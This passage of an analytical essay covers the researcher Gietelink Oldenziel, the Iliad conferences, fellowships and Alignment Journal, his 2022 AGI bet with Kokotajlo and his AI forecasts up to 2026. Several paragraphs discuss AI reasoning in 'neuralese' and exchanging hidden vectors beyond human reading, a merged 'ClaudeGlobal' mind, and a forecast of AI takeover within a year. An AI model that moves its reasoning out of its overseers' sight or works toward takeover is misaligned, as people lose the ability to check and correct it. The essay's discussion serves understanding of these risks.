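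### ILIAD and the Carnegie Mellon meetings

The ILIAD conferences follow Ammann's preferred route into the field. Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel (2024) announced the first in June 2024. *Announcing ILIAD* lists tracks on SLT, computational mechanics, agent foundations and the incentives of agents in causal models. Wentworth led another track on how the subjects fit together, and Kosoy, Garrabrant and Crutchfield were among the advertised speakers. Participants could propose and run their own sessions. Tickets were free, and help with travel and accommodation was available according to need.

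Agent foundations has its own, smaller meeting at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* (2025) proposed topics such as decision theory, reasoning with limited resources and natural abstractions. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) announced the next meeting, which Iliad counted as the third in the series. *Announcing ILIAD2* (2025) and *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* (2026) cover the later ILIAD conferences. Gietelink Oldenziel's profile lists the announcements of all five meetings below.

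| Meeting | Dates | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| ILIAD, Berkeley | 28 August–3 September 2024 | About 120 |
| Agent Foundations, Pittsburgh | 3–7 March 2025 | 30–40 planned |
| ILIAD 2, Berkeley | 25–29 August 2025 | More than 100 planned |
| Agent Foundations, Pittsburgh | 2–6 March 2026 | About 35 planned |
| ILIAD 3, Berkeley | 3–7 August 2026 | 150–200 planned |

The 2024 conference also produced a volume of nine workshop papers. It took more than eight months, which Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) called "silly" in *Proceedings of ILIAD*. They also faulted their review process, which had randomly assigned two reviews to each person who submitted a paper, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. Random assignment was especially unsuitable if, as Gietelink Oldenziel believes, only insiders can judge novel research. For the second issue, they planned to finish within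 two months and pay about $200 for a useful review and twice that for an exceptional one. Reviewers would receive another $100 for writing the abstract they wished they had read before starting the paper, which would be public so that readers could learn more than whether the editors had accepted it.

Evidence that the meetings changed anyone's research is mostly anecdotal. In *Research Reflections*, a researcher describes writing a paper for ILIAD that unexpectedly connected several ideas, including Garrabrant's factored sets, which then seemed "urgently interesting". At the 2026 conference, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, for 90 minutes. The transcript by gustaf (2026) begins with Yudkowsky's view that current human institutions cannot align superintelligence, which Irving strongly disagreed with.

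### Courses, fellowships and a journal

In February 2026, Iliad's *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship* introduced a month-long course and a three-month mentored research fellowship. Iliad had earlier held a six-week residency with PIBBSS. According to their call, the aim was for researchers to win philanthropic funding afterwards, either for their own new research groups or for other research projects. Of everything built since 2023, the residency comes closest to the venture-capital plan. Iliad still hopes to incubate more research bets like Timaeus and Simplex.

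The first Intensive, in April 2026, accepted 16 of 40 applicants and paid each participant a $5,000 stipend. Five of its twenty one-day modules covered agency, five covered learning theory, and the rest covered interpretability, safety guarantees and alignment in general. Agent foundations was the named subject of one module. Gietelink Oldenziel helped write the material and released it with Lang and Udell as *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*, which includes lecture notes and solved exercises. This is recognisably the course that MacDermott had suggested, but it is for students with strong mathematics instead of the established academics Gietelink Oldenziel had wanted to persuade. In the fellowship, too, mentors guide newcomers, as is usual at MATS.

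*Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* gives one selection criterion for the programmes from August onwards, "estimated mathematical strength". That is easier to assess than the three qualities he listed in 2023, but it does not show whether a person cares about alignment. Fellows starting in September received $6,000 a month for travel and housing. In August, *Announcing: Iliad's New 2026 Fellowships* added three more cohorts, lasting 11 to 14 weeks, on the grounds that little time remains before powerful AI. Such short programmes cannot produce expertise that, on his theory of progress, takes years to develop. They make more sense if the recruits already have deep mathematical knowledge and need only learn where to apply it.

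The Alignment Journal grew out of the experiment with the proceedings. Gietelink Oldenziel's profile lists its first announcement, *An Alignment Journal* (March 2026), but Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay run the journal as managing editors. By September, it had a senior editorial board of eight, including Kosoy and Murfet, and was inviting selected papers before a general opening planned for October. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year, with additional support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. ILIAD helped with operations.

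The editors want claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", and they welcome impossibility theorems, refutations and failed attempts at formalisation. A record of failures would help funders recognise the False Prophets. A paper should be the best thing at least a few people in the field could read when it appears, a standard that suits work only a few experts can judge.

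A journal also exists to make research legible, and the aims of *An Alignment Journal* include citations, permanent records and indexing. A commenter who asked whether it would take very speculative philosophy was told that reviewers might not be able to improve such work, and that "even a slight perception of softness" could be damaging in a new journal. But the commenter was also told that there would be no point in starting a journal that excluded the work that matters.

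## His forecasts of AI progress, from a bet about 2030 to the posts of 2026

The short fellowships of 2026 make sense only if powerful AI is close. Gietelink Oldenziel has not always believed that it is, and some years earlier he bet money against it.

### The bet with Daniel Kokotajlo

In a LessWrong comment, Gietelink Oldenziel announced a bet with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects AI to advance very quickly. He paid Kokotajlo $1,000 upfront, and Kokotajlo will pay him $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there is no artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2030. AGI usually means an AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. The alignment researcher Ramana Kumar is the arbiter, and the guideline is whether he agrees on 6/7/2030 that "there is convincing evidence that there is an operational Artificial General Intelligence". The two bettors also promised to renegotiate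 in good faith if something unforeseen happened. The bet seems to date from 2022.

The sceptic pays first in a bet like this because, after AGI arrives, the believer might have no use for his winnings or nobody to collect them from.

If the chance of AGI is p, Gietelink Oldenziel can expect to receive $1,100 × (1 − p). Ignoring interest, he breaks even on his $1,000 when p is 1/11, or about 9%, so he would seem to have put the chance of AGI lower than that. But he also gave up eight years of returns on the money.

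| Real return available elsewhere, per year | Value of $1,000 after eight years | Chance of AGI at which he breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | 9.1% |
| 0.5% | $1,041 | 5.4% |
| 1% | $1,083 | 1.6% |
| 2% | $1,172 | None: he loses even if AGI is impossible |

If he can earn more than about 1.2% a year elsewhere, the bet is not a good investment for him, however likely he is to win. Kokotajlo got a cheap loan that he won't have to repay if he is right, and he could have accepted it with almost any view. So the bet shows which side each man took, but not how confident he was.

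The ambiguity of "AGI" is another problem. In 2024 Gietelink Oldenziel complained that people use the term for vastly different things, and that what he had thought everyone meant by AGI was now called ASI, artificial superintelligence. Kumar could therefore find convincing evidence of AGI in a system much less capable than what Gietelink Oldenziel had in mind when he paid.

He believed that general intelligence exists, but doubted whether the methods of the time would produce it. In another comment, he pointed out that evolution selected people for reproductive fitness, through proxies such as being well fed and having status, yet they became able to go to the moon. He took this as a sign that general intelligence is a coherent thing, distinct from a collection of specific skills.

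### Brain efficiency and extreme probabilities

In April 2023 he offered $250 to anyone who would check Jacob Cannell's claims about the efficiency of the brain. The offer drew 170 comments, and he announced the awards in July. Cannell had argued that the brain is close to the physical limits on computation per unit of energy. Some accounts of a sudden AI takeover assume that an AI could redesign its own hardware to become thousands of times more efficient than a person, which would be impossible if Cannell is right.

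Even if Cannell is completely right, there is still a lot of room for faster AI. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and a 100-megawatt data centre draws as much power as five million brains. Energy per operation also doesn't measure how well an algorithm uses its operations or how much it learns from each example. The dispute is more relevant to how an AI could gain an advantage than to when one will arrive.

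In March 2024 he co-wrote a post on whether extreme values of P(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction, are epistemically justified. The question is reasonable because extreme probabilities require a lot of evidence. Moving from even odds to 99% takes 6.6 bits, and moving to 99.9% takes about 10. For an event with no precedent, most of that evidence has to come from theoretical argument, and people who have studied the arguments for years still disagree about them.

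### Why his timelines lengthened in 2024

About a year after OpenAI released GPT-4, Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that his timelines, or estimates of the time left until AGI, were lengthening. He had long doubted that developers could reach AGI by training ever larger language models. In his view, GPT-4 had done only about as well as predicted by the scaling laws, the empirical curves that relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Proponents of short timelines had hinted at a series of further innovations, but he did not think these had materialised. He expected computing power to grow about another thousandfold and data perhaps tenfold.

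He called it clearly false that the models merely parrot text or cannot reason abstractly, and corrected an interview in which Murfet had attributed a similar view to him. His timelines had lengthened, but by his own account a single discovery could shorten them at any moment. He thought that only one obstacle might remain on the way to superintelligence, that he probably knew what it was, and that it might not be very hard to overcome.

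One of his reasons was already weak when he gave it. He wrote that chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, did not improve things much. A commenter replied that in the original experiments it had raised a Google model's score on a set of problems from 18% to 57%. The commenter later added that GPT-4 reasoned this way without being asked, and did much worse when told to give only a number. So the baseline Gietelink Oldenziel was using already included the gain from chain-of-thought. By 2026 he was describing written reasoning as the way current AIs think.

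The replies also discussed sample efficiency, or how much a learner gets out of each piece of data. One commenter estimated that a person takes in about a billion tokens by adulthood, whereas leading models need orders of magnitude more. Another participant used 50 trillion tokens as an example, which is 50,000 times the person's total. The first commenter inferred that much better learning algorithms remained to be discovered.

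The commenter replied that this may make no difference to timelines. A method that needs less data might still need an enormous amount of computing power, and existing methods, which need more data, might produce an equally capable AI researcher with the same computing power. Poor sample efficiency would delay progress only if the data ran out first. The commenter thought that real data, reused several times, would last until training runs cost about $100 billion, up from about $100 million at the time.

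A sceptic in the thread tested this argument on the game of Go. The sceptic asked whether a model trained only on human games from before 2014 would ever play as well as AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself and had a rating above 3200. The sceptic expected the model to imitate players rated up to 2800, who by the standard formula would score about 9% against an opponent rated 3200. The other side answered that such a model learns what every player in the data knows, and that tuning might bring out more of this knowledge than any one player has. That is plausible for skills that some human already has, but it is less clear how a model would surpass every human.

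The sceptic made the same point about civilisation, arguing that people created the internet even though early humans had none to learn from. The answer was that this took something like 100,000 years, because people first had to work out general ways of thinking and pass them on. Language models, like modern people, start with those skills in their data.

Another participant described how AGI could arrive even if scaling does not produce it directly. Developers scale up models until they are useful for AI research, the models find better algorithms, developers use those algorithms to train models that are better at research, and the cycle repeats. Gietelink Oldenziel's doubts about large transformers are a weak objection to this route, because the models only need to be good enough to help find whatever is missing.

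### What current AIs lack

His post of August 2026, *Features that current AIs don't have that future AIs will have*, names four such features. The most important is continual learning. People's brains change all the time, and people have some choice over what they learn from, whereas a deployed model's weights stay the same until its developers update it. The model can still learn within a conversation, but Gietelink Oldenziel thinks the lack of lasting updates is plausibly the main reason AIs have not directly displaced most knowledge workers. He does not think intelligence is the constraint, because current AIs seem to him much more intelligent than the average worker. They dominate in fields where humanity has produced huge amounts of data, such as mathematics and programming, but struggle with the peculiarities of a particular job or boss.

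This is the 2024 argument about sample efficiency again, with a more specific claim about where the inefficiency matters. Developers have been responding by buying the missing data. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry worth about $10 billion that hires experts to build practice environments for specific kinds of work, such as cross-border leveraged buyouts, with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. These environments can cover a profession, but it is harder to see how they could cover the habits of a particular office, which is where Gietelink Oldenziel's argument is most convincing.

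Continual learning would also affect safety testing. Evaluators now test a model before its release and assume that users will get the same model. If the weights keep changing after release, the test results may no longer apply to the model in use.

The other three features concern communication. "Neuralese" is reasoning in activation vectors, the lists of numbers inside a network, instead of in words. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers can hold 64,000 bits. "Telepathy" is the exchange of such vectors between AIs. "ClaudeGlobal" is the single mind that might result if all running copies of Anthropic's Claude shared enough information. He thinks a hive mind like this is possible, as is the future many people picture, in which millions of separate AIs trade and compete.

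The main objection in the comments was to the word "will". People can check a model's reasoning when it is in English, but would lose this check if it reasoned in neuralese. One commenter argued that AI companies could reasonably agree to ban neuralese, and suggested alternative titles such as "Features of future AIs that we could collectively decide to avoid". Another was pessimistic about a ban and cited Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who co-signed a 2025 paper on the value of readable reasoning and a year later co-authored one on models that reason without words. Others thought a senior academic's name on a paper was poor evidence of his views.

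Someone then asked whether the critic would also scold a person who predicted higher bread prices after a bad harvest. The critic answered that higher prices do some good, because they bring in grain from elsewhere, whereas staff who refused to work on neuralese would lower the risk of extinction. The critic has a point about the title, which states as certain what the text describes as only plausible. But the objection doesn't address the technical claim, and it will be hard to enforce a ban on companies that expect neuralese to make their models more capable.

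### Superintelligence by Christmas

In September 2026 Gietelink Oldenziel, who had been the sceptic in the bet with Kokotajlo, published *Superintelligence this Christmas*. He thought it plausible that a strong form of recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better AIs, was imminent or already under way. If companies kept racing, he thought, the world might be on track for superintelligence by that Christmas. He noted that this was much faster than any forecast, including *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues had published in 2025 and that many readers had found outrageously fast.

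The change is smaller than it looks in one respect, since he had said in 2024 that the last obstacle could be overcome at any time. In 2026 he added a mechanism, which resembles the cycle that the commenter had described to him two years earlier. It also makes the September post easier to reconcile with the August one, because AIs could lack continual learning in August and have it by December if other AIs were doing the research.

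In October he asked how many AI agents were running unattended, and proposed counting as a "digital mind" any agent that works continuously for more than 24 hours without human intervention. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate from projected shipments of memory chips that hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the most capable current models, or billions based on cheaper ones. This is an estimate of capacity, and the number of agents that meet his definition could be far smaller. The count would also mean little in the ClaudeGlobal case, where millions of agents would form a single mind.

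The best evidence for his mechanism came in November from METR, an independent organisation that had spent three months inside Anthropic. According to invertedpassion, METR found that AI research there was progressing roughly twice as fast as in October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's own use of AI. Anthropic did not let METR publish many of the data points, and it had an interest in appearing to accelerate ahead of a stock market listing.

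Doubling the pace of progress would still fall far short of what a Christmas deadline requires. If superintelligence was eight years away at the old pace, reaching it in the three and a half months before Christmas would require an average pace about 27 times as fast. A pace that started at twice the old one and doubled every month would produce only about two and a half years' worth of progress in that time. Christmas is realistic only if superintelligence was already much closer than most people thought, or if a single discovery could replace years of ordinary progress. Gietelink Oldenziel's idea of one last obstacle is a version of the second possibility.

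Other forecasters moved in his direction after METR's report, though mostly not as far. Earlier in the year, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects it by 2030 and considers 2027 plausible. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that an intelligence explosion will start in 2027, according to *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026). *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause.

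Der Spiegel (2026) had presented a more sceptical view in the summer, in an interview with Yang, who said that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AIs evaluate their own results poorly. Anthropic's developers used AI to write more than 80% of their code but had to check it line by line. These are good reasons to think the cycle still needs people, but they do not rule out a large acceleration with people involved, which is what METR found.

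On 3 December, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *AI #197* that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. He was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5. Three weeks before Christmas, the public models are not superintelligent, though companies may have better ones that they have not released.

The bet has three and a half years left, and Gietelink Oldenziel's forecast now implies he will probably lose it. If the chance of AGI by the test date is 80%, he can expect to get back $220 of his $1,000, before inflation.
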